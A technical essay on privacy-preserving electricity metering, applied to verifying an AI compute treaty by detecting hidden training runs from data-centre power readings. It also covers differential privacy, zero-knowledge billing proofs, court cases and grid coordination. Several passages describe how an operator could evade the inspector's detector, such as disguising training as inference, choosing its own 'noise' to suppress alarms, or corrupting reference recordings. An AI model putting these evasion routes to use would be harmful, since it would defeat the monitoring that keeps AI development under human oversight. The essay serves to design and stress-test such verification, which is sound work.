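P(A(D<sub>1</sub>) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(A(D<sub>2</sub>) ∈ S)

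S might be all published totals above 1 megawatt. At ε = 0.1, a total that high can be at most 1.1 times as likely with one version of the family's data as with the other. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

Acs and Castelluccia (2012), in *DREAM*, explain ε with a guessing game. An attacker who initially thinks a claim about one person is equally likely to be true or false can then guess correctly at most 1 / (1 + e<sup>−ε</sup>) of the time. This limit is 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 2.

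Most researchers achieve this with the Laplace mechanism. They first work out the sensitivity Δ, which is the most that one protected item can change the true result. They then add a random number x from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

p(x) = (1 / 2λ) × e<sup>−|x|/λ</sup>, with scale λ = Δ / ε

The average size of the noise, ignoring its sign, is λ. Changing one item shifts the true result by at most Δ, which changes the likelihood of any published figure by a factor of at most e<sup>Δ/λ</sup>, or e<sup>ε</sup>.

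In an example from Acs and Castelluccia, three homes use 300, 100 and 50 units of energy in one period and 300, 400 and 150 in the next. They want ε = 0.5 for the two published totals together. The home with the highest use accounts for 600 units over both periods, so the noise needs a scale of 600 / 0.5 = 1,200. The true totals are only 450 and 850, so three homes are far too few. (Strictly, Δ should be the most that a home could use, not the most that one of these three did.)

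### What the noise costs in a street

Acs and Castelluccia have the meters add the noise in small shares, because a utility that added it would first see the exact readings. Each of N meters adds the difference between two random numbers from a gamma distribution with shape 1/N and scale λ, and the N differences add up to Laplace noise with scale λ. One share is too small to protect a home's reading, so the meters also mask their readings to let the utility recover only the noisy total.

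If some meters fail, the total has too little noise. To tolerate M failures, each meter uses the shape parameter 1/(N − M), which makes the total noisier than necessary when all the meters work. This also covers up to M dishonest meters that leave out their share of the noise. A utility can also cheat by overstating the size of the group, so that every meter adds too little noise. Fixing the group size in advance would prevent this.

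In simulations with ε = 1 for each ten-minute reading, the average error in the total for 100 homes was 13%. It fell to 7% when each group contained homes with similar daily use, because the largest reading was then closer to the average.

But the ε values of successive readings add up. Twelve ten-minute readings at ε = 1 each give ε = 12 over two hours, and a day's 144 readings give ε = 144, which guarantees almost no privacy. Acs and Castelluccia found that even large groups did a poor job of hiding whether anyone was active at home. Details of that activity were better protected. An attacker who knew an appliance's load signature and usual hours of use still misjudged when it was switched on by at least 1.7 hours on average.

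Real readings have proved harder to protect. Researchers with a year of five-minute readings from 40 Austrian homes treated each day as a separate home, giving a group of 14,052. With ε = 1 for a whole day, about half of the published values were within 5% of the true figure, but the worst was off by 45%. Smoothing the published curve reduced the worst error to 12%. This did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because no calculation on the noisy figures alone can reveal more about a home than those figures already do. The researchers concluded that a group needs thousands of homes, but others later reported useful totals for fewer than 600.

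One home in the Austrian data also had implausibly high readings, and scaling the noise to them would have made the error about ten times larger. The researchers ignored the top 5% of daily profiles when they set the noise, which leaves the heaviest users with weaker protection than the stated ε implies.

A home can also produce the noise physically. *Differentially Private Smart Metering with Battery Recharging* (Backes and Meiser, 2012) proposes using a battery to randomly raise or lower the power that the home draws from the grid. Laplace noise can be arbitrarily large, but a battery can only change the reading by a limited amount. If the battery can supply or absorb at most 2 kilowatts and the meter reads 5, the home must be using at least 3. A reading that is possible for one dataset and impossible for its neighbour breaks the definition at any ε. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential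 privacy, allows rare exceptions by adding a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

Marks, Montano and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy Applied To Smart Meters*, reviewed 55 papers and found only seven that used batteries. They mention doubts about whether the differential privacy guarantee still holds with batteries, and an estimate that the batteries for one meter could cost $1,000 and last two years.

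### Noise against appliance recognition

Some researchers protect the appliance instead of the household, so they can add noise to a single home's readings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Preserving in Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, derived theoretical bounds on how ε affects NILM's accuracy. Xiao, Alduaij and Weng, in *A Unified Privacy-Preserving Framework for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, tested the idea on ten days of one-minute readings. They call two readings neighbours if they differ in the power of one appliance, and they add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation

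σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)) / ε

They set Δ at 1,000 watts and δ at 0.01. The utility tells authorised companies how large σ is, so that their NILM programs can allow for the noise, and keeps it secret from everyone else. The scores are averages for two NILM programs:

| Noise (σ) | ε per reading | F1 score, σ known | F1 score, σ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 W | 6.21 | 0.798 | 0.643 |
| 1,000 W | 3.11 | 0.783 | 0.523 |
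| 1,500 W | 2.07 | 0.776 | 0.407 |

The gap between the last two columns represents strong protection against outsiders only if σ stays secret. An outsider could estimate σ from how much the readings jump from minute to minute when little is changing in the home, and should then do about as well as an authorised company. The F1 scores of nearly 0.8 are therefore a better guide to what the noise hides.

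The formal guarantee is also weak. The formula for σ is proven only for ε below 1. Xiao and colleagues also give the rule for combining readings, which adds up their δ values. With δ = 0.01 per one-minute reading, the total reaches 1 after 100 minutes, and the guarantee then no longer limits what the readings can reveal.

### One facility instead of a thousand homes

Giaconi and colleagues name data centres among the customers for whom meter privacy matters most. But differential privacy is poorly suited to a single site. Added noise can hide one household's power use with little effect on a street's total, whereas enough noise to hide a lone facility's use would make its readings useless.

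Suppose 1,000 homes together draw 1 MW and one family wants to hide a 2 kW appliance in a single reading at ε = 1. The noise needs a scale of 2 kW, or 0.2% of the total, which the utility would hardly notice. If a facility's operator instead wants to hide whether it is running a 100 MW training job, the noise needs a scale of 100 MW, which is as large as the job.

Laplace noise with a scale of 100 MW would protect only one reading. If the meter adds fresh noise to every five-minute average, the inspector can average the readings to remove most of it. The noise in a single reading has a standard deviation of 141 MW, but averaging a day's 288 readings reduces that to about 8 MW, so a 100 MW job would stand out. To keep ε at 1 for the whole day with independent Laplace noise, the meter would have to add noise with a scale of 28.8 gigawatts to each reading.

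An operator could reduce the difference that the noise has to hide by replacing training with inference that draws the same average power. The noise would then have to hide only the training cycle, a swing of perhaps 30 MW. But the inspector needs at least two readings a second to detect that cycle, which makes 600 readings in five minutes. Protecting all of them at ε = 1 in the same way would take noise with a scale of 18 GW.

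### The limit on detection

Better noise or a better detector can't solve this problem, because it follows from the definition. Let S be all the published results that would make the inspector raise an alarm. If a load trace with training and a load trace without it are neighbours, the definition says that

detection rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-alarm rate

Exchanging the two traces and considering the results that raise no alarm gives another limit:

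1 − false-alarm rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × (1 − detection rate)

According to *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019), Wasserman and Zhou proposed this way of reading the guarantee in 2010. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies it to the 2020 US census, points out that the limit holds for every procedure that satisfies the definition, though some procedures allow even less detection. These are the highest detection rates that the two inequalities permit:

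| ε | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

At ε = 1, an inspector who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would miss at least 97.3% of training. The simulated detector of Kimpson and colleagues found at least 96% of training at that rate, which would require an ε of at least ln(96), or about 4.6. Over a day, it caught at least 87% of the runs that used the best disguise, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which would require an ε of at least 6.8 for the whole day.

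Laplace noise requires an even larger ε. If the meter published one noisy number per facility, the inspector would set the threshold 3.9 noise scales above the value expected without training to get a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detecting 96% of training would then require ε = 6.4, at which some results are about 600 times as likely with training as without.

*Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) notes that at ε of 5 or more, the guarantee allows an attacker choosing between two possibilities to be right almost every time. No operator would consider that secret, but any ε small enough to protect the operator also prevents detection, because the inspector and the attacker are trying to answer the same question.

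### Protecting only chosen details

The treaty does not require the operator to hide that it is training, so the definition of neighbours can change. Two load traces that both include training could be neighbours if the runs differ only in batch size, while a trace with training and one without would not be. Differential privacy would then no longer limit how well the inspector can detect whether training took place.

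The Pufferfish framework, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced, makes this precise. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) describes it as a generalisation of differential privacy that protects whichever pairs of hypotheses its users choose. They have to specify the possible secrets, the pairs that should be hard to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions θ that could have produced the data. For every such pair s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, every θ and every set S of results, the procedure must satisfy

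P(A(X) ∈ S | s<sub>1</sub>, θ) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(A(X) ∈ S | s<sub>2</sub>, θ)

and the same with s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> exchanged. As *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) shows, ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which all neighbouring datasets form the pairs and θ can be anything.

*Blowfish Privacy* (2013) offers a simpler way to choose the pairs, by linking any two values that an outsider should not be able to tell apart. An operator might link batch sizes of 4 and 8 million tokens, 8 and 16 million, and 16 and 32 million. Each link adds ε to the privacy bound, so 4 and 32 million, which are three links apart, get only the weaker guarantee of 3ε. A rival might learn that the batch is large without learning its exact size.

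Adding noise to the power readings would not hide the batch size while still showing that there is a training cycle. On the same cluster, doubling the batch size doubles the length of the cycle. Two smooth cycles of the same amplitude but different frequency differ from each other about 1.4 times as much as either differs from a flat load with the same average, so noise large enough to hide which cycle was present would also hide whether there was a cycle at all.

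The noise has to be added to a result calculated from the readings, and that result should depend strongly on whether the facility is training and only weakly on the batch size. The line tracker's score might be suitable. Suppose, for illustration, that inference scores 0.7, training with the smaller batch 2.0, and training with the larger batch 2.2. Hiding the batch size at ε = 1 requires Laplace noise with a scale of 0.2. The gap between inference and training with the smaller batch is 1.3, or 6.5 times that scale, so the inspector could still detect training 96% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate.

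Real scores would vary between five-minute traces even without added noise, which would make detection harder. The calculation also depends on the largest difference that batch size could make to the score, and nobody seems to have published that figure. If batch size affected the score as much as the presence of training did, the method would fail.

The operator would also have to limit the number of reports. A report every five minutes at ε = 1 would soon reveal the batch size. Spreading a total of ε = 1 over 54 daily reports, one for each day of Meta's run, would require 54 times as much noise in each. In the example, even an inspector who averaged all 54 would then detect training less than 5% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate. A single report for the whole run works much better, but the inspector might have to wait weeks for it.

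### What the operator and the rival already know

Choosing the pairs requires listing in advance everything the operator wants to protect. A guarantee for batch size does not cover when a run started or how often it failed, so those details need their own pairs to be protected. The list itself might also be sensitive, because it shows an inspector which details the operator considers valuable.

The distributions θ have to cover what a rival might already believe. A guarantee based on the rival not knowing the model's size could fail once an employee revealed it. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) uses these distributions to handle data whose parts depend on one another, as batch size, model size and time per iteration do. Ordinary differential privacy avoids having to specify them by protecting one whole household, whose use is roughly independent of the others'. For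 a single facility, the only comparable unit is the whole load trace.

Releases that are harmless separately can also reveal sensitive information when combined, a problem that *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) addresses. For instance, a rival who knows the model's size needs both the time per iteration and the cluster's speed to calculate the batch size. The operator would therefore have to consider the meter's reports together with everything declared under the treaty.

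### Who adds the noise?

In the household schemes, a dishonest participant can expose the neighbours' data by adding too little noise. Under a treaty, the inspector also has to worry about an operator who adds too much noise or chooses its value to avoid the alarm. In the example above, the alarm threshold would be about 1.5, so an operator training with the smaller batch could avoid the alarm every time by subtracting 0.6 from the score and calling it noise. Honest noise would be −0.6 or lower in about one draw in 40, so a single report would not prove cheating.

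If the inspector adds the noise instead, the inspector sees the exact score before adding it. The noise might then protect the operator from the public or from other states, but not from the rival who owns the meter. The papers that Marks and colleagues reviewed also differ on this point. Among those that stated their assumption, about half treated whoever collected the readings as trusted and half did not.

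Splitting the job of adding noise, as household meters do, doesn't work well with only two parties, because each knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it from the result. Under Acs and Castelluccia's rule for failures, if one of two participants may be dishonest, each must add the full noise. This protects the operator if the inspector cheats, but the operator can still choose a convenient number for its own noise.

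The noise would therefore have to come from a device that both sides trust. Each side could give it a secret random number between 0 and 1 before the measurement. The device would add the two and drop any whole number, which leaves a result that neither side can predict or control if the other chose at random. It would then convert that result u into Laplace noise:

x = −λ × ln(1 − 2|u − ½|), with a minus sign in front if u is below ½

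Neither side would learn x, but both would know its distribution, which the inspector needs to set a threshold. The device would also have to be the inspector's only way to measure the facility's power. Acs and Castelluccia's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who puts another meter on the cable outside, and the facility's utility already has one.

Both sides could test the device by feeding it known load traces many times and counting the results. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this kind of audit, which gives a lower bound on the true ε. The audit can therefore show that a device leaks more than it should, but can't prove that it doesn't. A device with a hidden fault might also pass every test and then behave differently in use, for example by no longer adding noise after a particular date. The two sides would still need to inspect its design and hardware.

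## Can the meter answer the treaty's question without releasing the readings?

Noise protects an operator only by making the inspector's answer less reliable. Private billing, another method from household research, keeps the answer exact while withholding the readings. The customer's own equipment calculates the bill and proves to the utility that the total is correct. The method doesn't need a group of homes to mask each customer's readings, so it suits a single facility better than most household methods do. But a treaty rule may be more complicated than a price list, and inspectors who receive an alarm will want more information than the alarm alone provides.

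### How a customer can prove a bill

A monthly total isn't enough to bill customers whose tariffs charge more in the evening than at night. In the British scheme that Jawurek and colleagues describe, customers who choose such a tariff give the supplier detailed readings. Private billing would let them keep those readings to themselves. Molina-Markham and colleagues proposed a version in 2010, and Rial and Danezis published a more general one in 2011. Both use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

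The meter first makes a commitment to each reading. This is a number that fixes the reading without revealing it, rather like a sealed envelope. A common form is

C = g<sup>r</sup> × h<sup>s</sup>

where r is the reading, s is a secret random number, and g and h are public. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work backwards to the exponents. The meter signs C and sends it to the utility, but gives r and s only to the customer.

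Here is a bill with three readings:

| Period | Reading (kWh) | Price per kWh | Cost | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2 | 10 cents | 20 cents | 17 |
| Evening | 5 | 30 cents | 150 cents | 4 |
| Morning | 1 | 20 cents | 20 cents | 9 |

The customer adds up the costs to get 190 cents. Weighting the secret numbers by the same prices gives 10 × 17 + 30 × 4 + 20 × 9 = 470. The customer sends the utility only these two totals. The utility has the three commitments and the price list, so it can check whether

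C<sub>1</sub><sup>10</sup> × C<sub>2</sub><sup>30</sup> × C<sub>3</sub><sup>20</sup> = g<sup>190</sup> × h<sup>470</sup>

Raising a commitment to a power multiplies both its exponents by that number, and multiplying commitments adds their exponents, so the two sides match if the bill is right. A customer who wanted to pay only 150 cents would need a different second total that still made the equation true. Finding one is as hard as working out which power of g equals h, and no known method can do that on an ordinary computer when the prime is large enough. The readings are protected even against unlimited computing power, because every possible reading has some secret number that would have produced the same commitment.

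This simple check works when the price depends only on the time. Rial and Danezis also cover tariffs in which the price changes with the amount used. The customer then has to prove, for each reading, that the bill uses the correct row of the price list.

The bill can still reveal the readings if the utility chooses the prices freely. With prices of 1, 100 and 10,000 cents, the same customer would owe 10,502 cents, and the utility could tell from the digits that the readings were 2, 5 and 1. Three ordinary price lists applied to the same readings would usually reveal them too, because the utility could solve three equations for three unknowns. The two sides to a treaty would therefore have to agree in advance on the formula and on how often the inspector may apply it.

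### From a price list to a treaty rule

In a treaty, the inspector owns the meter but shouldn't see the readings, so the meter would have to send the readings to the operator and only the commitments to the inspector. The operator would also need to choose the secret numbers, because an inspector who could predict them could find each reading by testing every possible value against the commitment. A meter that reports up to 100 MW in steps of 1 kW has only about 100,000 possible readings. Letting the operator choose doesn't weaken the inspector's check, because the commitment fixes the reading whatever the secret number is. The operator can also recompute each commitment to check that the meter used the number it was given.

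The easiest rule to prove is a limit on energy, though such a limit constrains computing only weakly. The operator calculates a bill in which every price is 1, then proves that the total is no higher than the limit. If a facility uses 90, 100 and 97 MWh on three days and the limit is 300, the operator has 13 MWh to spare. The operator writes that gap in binary, as 8 + 4 + 1, commits to each digit, and proves that each is 0 or 1 and that they add up to the gap. Nine digits cover every gap from 0 to 511, so the inspector learns only that the total is within the limit. An operator who had used 310 MWh would have a gap of −10, which no combination of the digits can produce.

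A yes or no from a training detector would be more useful, but it is harder to prove. The first step of the line tracker that Kimpson and colleagues simulated is much like calculating a bill. To find the strength of one frequency, the program multiplies each reading by a fixed weight taken from a wave and adds up the results. The weights act as prices, though some are negative. The program then squares numbers, finds medians, takes logarithms and searches for the best path through 36 frames with 23 frequency bins each, and each of these steps needs its own proof.

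An operator could prove fairly easily that there was an alarm, by showing one path that scores above the threshold, but proving that there was none means ruling out every path. The efficient search does this by comparing each bin with every bin in the frame before it, which takes 23 × 23 × 35, or about 18,500, comparisons for five minutes of readings. A compliant operator would have to supply this second kind of proof 288 times a day. General-purpose proof systems can handle calculations of this size, but nobody seems to have published a proof for a training detector, so the computation required is unknown.

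Alternatively, a sealed computer that both sides trust could run any detector and send out only the result, much as Baker and colleagues propose for sensor readings. With a proof that the result was calculated correctly, the operator can use any computer, and the inspector has to trust only the meter. Neither arrangement makes the detector more accurate, so a correctly calculated result can still be a false alarm.

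### What an alarm has to disclose

An inspector can't do much with a bare "yes". To investigate, the inspector needs to know at least which meter raised the alarm, when the alarm started and how long it lasted. The operator can then offer an explanation, such as a large batch of inference that ran at a regular pace. If the inspector doesn't accept the explanation, someone has to look at the readings or at the work itself.

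Commitments allow the operator to disclose only the disputed readings. The operator reveals those readings and their secret numbers, and the inspector recalculates the commitments to confirm that nobody has altered the readings. At 20 readings a second, a five-minute trace has 6,000 readings, or about 0.35% of a day's total. But five minutes is enough to show the length of a training cycle. Revealing only which bins the tracker followed would still narrow a 1 Hz cycle to a range of about 6%, since each bin is 0.06 Hz wide.

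An honest operator therefore loses some secrecy with each false alarm. The test that combines evidence over a whole day has a target of one such disclosure in 1,000 days, which an operator could tolerate much more easily than the three a day that a 1% false-alarm rate for single periods would cause.

Not every alarm would need to lead to disclosure. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could account for enough of its chips' time to show that too little remains for a violation. One unexplained two-hour alarm across 10,000 chips would leave 20,000 chip-hours in doubt. Training Llama 3's largest model took about 26 million chip-hours at the speed Meta reported, so the alarm could hide less than 0.1% of such a run. An operator could privately prove that its total unexplained chip-hours were below an agreed allowance. The allowance would have to cover months or years, because an operator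 could spread a violation over many days by using up a daily allowance each day.

An operator could also refuse to disclose anything. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. They also recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would help protect an operator from a rival who used weak alarms as an excuse to demand secrets.

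### Checking work against the declaration

The detectors discussed so far look for signs of training. In the H200 experiment from November 2026, Kimpson instead used a signature check, which tests whether a chip's current draw looks like that of the work its operator has declared. The check doesn't need to learn from examples of training, and to evade it, an operator has to make training look like one of the declared jobs, not just unlike training.

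Kimpson clamped a probe around a cable powering the chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. For each five-second window, a program calculated 25 measurements that describe the shape of the current but not its strength. It then scored each window with an isolation forest, which repeatedly picks a measurement at random and splits the windows at a random value. An unusual window ends up by itself after only a few splits and so gets a high score. The program flagged windows that scored above a threshold set on separate recordings of declared work. It raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five successive windows, which started one second apart.

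On the test day, Kimpson had the chip alternate between declared inference and 192 hidden episodes of training. The recording cut four episodes short. The program detected all of the other 188, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The median delay was three seconds for episodes that set off a new alarm. Another 47 began while an earlier alarm was still on, and Kimpson counted them as detected because the program flagged few of the windows between episodes.

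The rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work comes mostly from an idle chip, which generated text for only 28 minutes and was idle when the alarm went off. There were no alarms during those 28 minutes, but the true rate during text generation could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. The test day included no separate recordings of prompt reading. Even one alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large facility, since monitoring 10,000 chips separately would produce about 27,000 alarms a day. Kimpson hasn't tested one probe on several chips, and the model in the experiment had only 168 million parameters.

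A classifier trained on labelled examples of training also detected all 188 episodes. It raised three alarms during the text generation and none while the chip was idle. The two methods differed more when the chip did undeclared ordinary computing unrelated to AI. The signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and the classifier never was. The signature check also scored this computing about the same as hidden training, so its alarm is evidence of undeclared work but not specifically of training. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The cause could be an honest mistake or a necessary change of plan.

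### Why the reference recordings matter

The program accepts whatever resembles its reference recordings, so those recordings have to contain all the work the treaty permits and nothing else. When Kimpson built and calibrated the check using only text generation, the gap was obvious because the check was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Other faults in the reference made it miss hidden training without raising any extra alarms, so a monitor that raises few alarms may still be faulty.

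Inspectors can catch some of these faults by having the chip run a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off. In such a test, the working check flagged every window, while one of the broken versions flagged only 0.17%. Kimpson also recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, which should span several days. In a small experiment, recordings from a single session led the program to flag 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

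Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem when they compare a warhead with a template, a warhead that they have accepted as genuine. Even a very accurate comparison is worthless if the template is a fake. An operator could use a private proof to show that a program correctly compared today's readings with the reference, but only someone who knew what the chips were doing when the reference was recorded could vouch for the reference itself.

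Making the recordings would expose a lot. The operator would have to list every kind of work it does and run each one while inspectors watch. It would need new recordings whenever it introduced work that looked different, which could alert a rival to a new service before its launch. The probe also sits close to the chip and takes readings at a rate similar to those researchers have used to extract details of a model's structure. A sealed computer could keep the raw recordings from the inspectors, but they would still learn what the operator was running by watching the runs.

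Baker and colleagues suggest recording the permitted work on the inspector's own chips. That would avoid the visits, but the inspector would need a copy of the work, and the recordings would have to match those from the operator's chips closely enough. Kimpson didn't test this.

### Two court cases about household readings

Technical limits on who sees the readings matter partly because people find new uses for data they already have. American courts have considered this problem in two cases about household meters, and the main issue in both was what the readings were used for.

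The city of Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility. It replaced its old meters with smart meters that took a reading every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but that meter recorded the same data. A residents' group sued, arguing that the data collection was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution.

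In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled partly in the group's favor. The judges compared the readings to a thermal camera that police had pointed at a house to find lamps for growing cannabis. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that using the camera was a search, and the judges thought 15-minute readings revealed at least as much. They also rejected the argument that residents had voluntarily given up their privacy by buying electricity. At that stage of the case, the judges had to accept the group's account of what the readings could reveal, so the ruling isn't independent evidence on that point.

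But the judges found the search reasonable, and the city won. The utility's staff collected the readings to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and the city's own rules barred them from giving the readings to police without a warrant or court order. The court warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave police easier access.

A treaty meter would have neither point in its favour, because it would take at least two readings a second and its purpose would be to catch violations. The judges remarked that using too much electricity was not yet a crime in Naperville, whereas it would violate a treaty that set an energy limit. The case concerned homes, which the Fourth Amendment protects especially strongly, so it isn't a direct precedent for data centres, but it suggests that a government's reason for collecting readings can matter as much as their detail.

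The second case shows what can happen when the purpose changes. For about a decade, according to the plaintiffs, police asked the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) for lists of customers in a zip code who used more than a certain amount of electricity. The police were looking for homes where people grew cannabis. SMUD searched the records of all 650,000 customers for each request, according to the *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented the residents who sued.

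The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, found that SMUD had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. SMUD had routinely given police the names, addresses and electricity use of customers in whole zip codes, in response to a SMUD form with the words "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. The judge ordered SMUD to stop giving out zip-code lists unless there really was an ongoing investigation. She rejected the claim that SMUD had violated the state constitution, and all the claims against the city and its police chief.

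In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, plaintiff Alfonso Nguyen describes a visit by two sheriff's deputies. They told him SMUD had reported high electricity use at his home and accused him of growing marijuana. Nguyen says nobody there had ever grown it, and that when he asked for a warrant, one deputy put a hand over his gun, called him a liar and threatened to arrest him. This is Nguyen's own account, published on his lawyers' website.

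The police asked only whether each home used more than a set amount of electricity, so they didn't need detailed load traces. A private proof would have hidden the readings and still put Nguyen on the list. Keeping the readings secret therefore doesn't protect anyone from false suspicion. That risk depends on how often the test is wrong and what people do with the answer.

False suspicion would be common under a treaty too. If inspectors caught three real violations in a year, alongside the roughly 110 false alarms expected at 300 innocent facilities, 97% of the alarms would be false. The treaty should therefore state what an inspector may ask for after an alarm, and operators should be able to respond before anyone treats them as guilty.

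Commitments could help prevent secondary use. An inspector who holds only commitments can't search old readings for something new, such as the dates of a rival's training runs. The operator has to keep the readings and secret numbers for as long as a dispute is possible, but could delete them afterwards. The commitments would then reveal nothing, even to someone with a quantum computer. (A quantum computer could let an operator fake a proof, so if one became available, the proofs would need a different kind of commitment.) New questions from an inspector would also be easier to notice, because the operator would have to help answer them. In Sacramento, by contrast, the residents' lawyers worked through nearly 100,000 pages of documents to establish what SMUD had been sharing.

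### What grid operators need to know

A treaty inspector wouldn't be the only outsider asking an AI facility about its power use. Grid operators need to know how much power a site will draw and when that might change suddenly. They also have confidential information of their own, such as the weak points of the network. Liu and colleagues review several ways for the two sides to coordinate and propose a new one:

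| Method | What the grid operator sends | What the data centre sends | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | Detailed network data | Detailed data about its work | Neither side wants to share so much |
| Repeated negotiation | Limited information in each round | Limited information in each round | Nobody knows how many rounds it will take |
| Price or carbon signals | Prices or carbon intensity | Nothing beyond the load itself | Electricity costs little compared with the value of training |
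| Liu and colleagues' method | A set of safe power schedules | Planned power and likely checkpoint times | Reveals when the site is training |

In the new method, the grid operator works out several power schedules that the network can safely supply. Any weighted average of these schedules is also safe, so if a site may draw 100 MW and then 60 MW in two successive hours, or 60 and then 100, it may also draw 80 in both. Drawing 100 in both is not necessarily safe, even though each hour's figure appears in one of the schedules. The data centre's operator then plans its work within these limits and sends back its planned power and the periods in which checkpoints may cause sudden drops. The grid operator uses this information to check that it has enough reserve power. Each side sends information only once, and neither has to describe its internal workings.

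Price signals disclose less, but they leave the data centre free to ignore the grid's needs. Liu and colleagues' method makes the planned load safe for the grid, at least in the simulated networks where they tested it. However, it doesn't quantify privacy loss, as ε or a leakage rate would. It is private only in the sense that the two sides exchange less information than they would in joint planning.

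That may not be enough for an AI operator. Sites that only run inference have no training checkpoints, so the grid operator could infer from a list of checkpoint times that the site is training, and roughly when. That information would be useful to a treaty inspector, but also to a rival's intelligence service. The AI operator could give the inspector the same plan and then use private proofs to show that each reading stayed within, say, 5% of it. This would confirm that the site's power use followed the plan, but not that the power was used for the work the operator declared.
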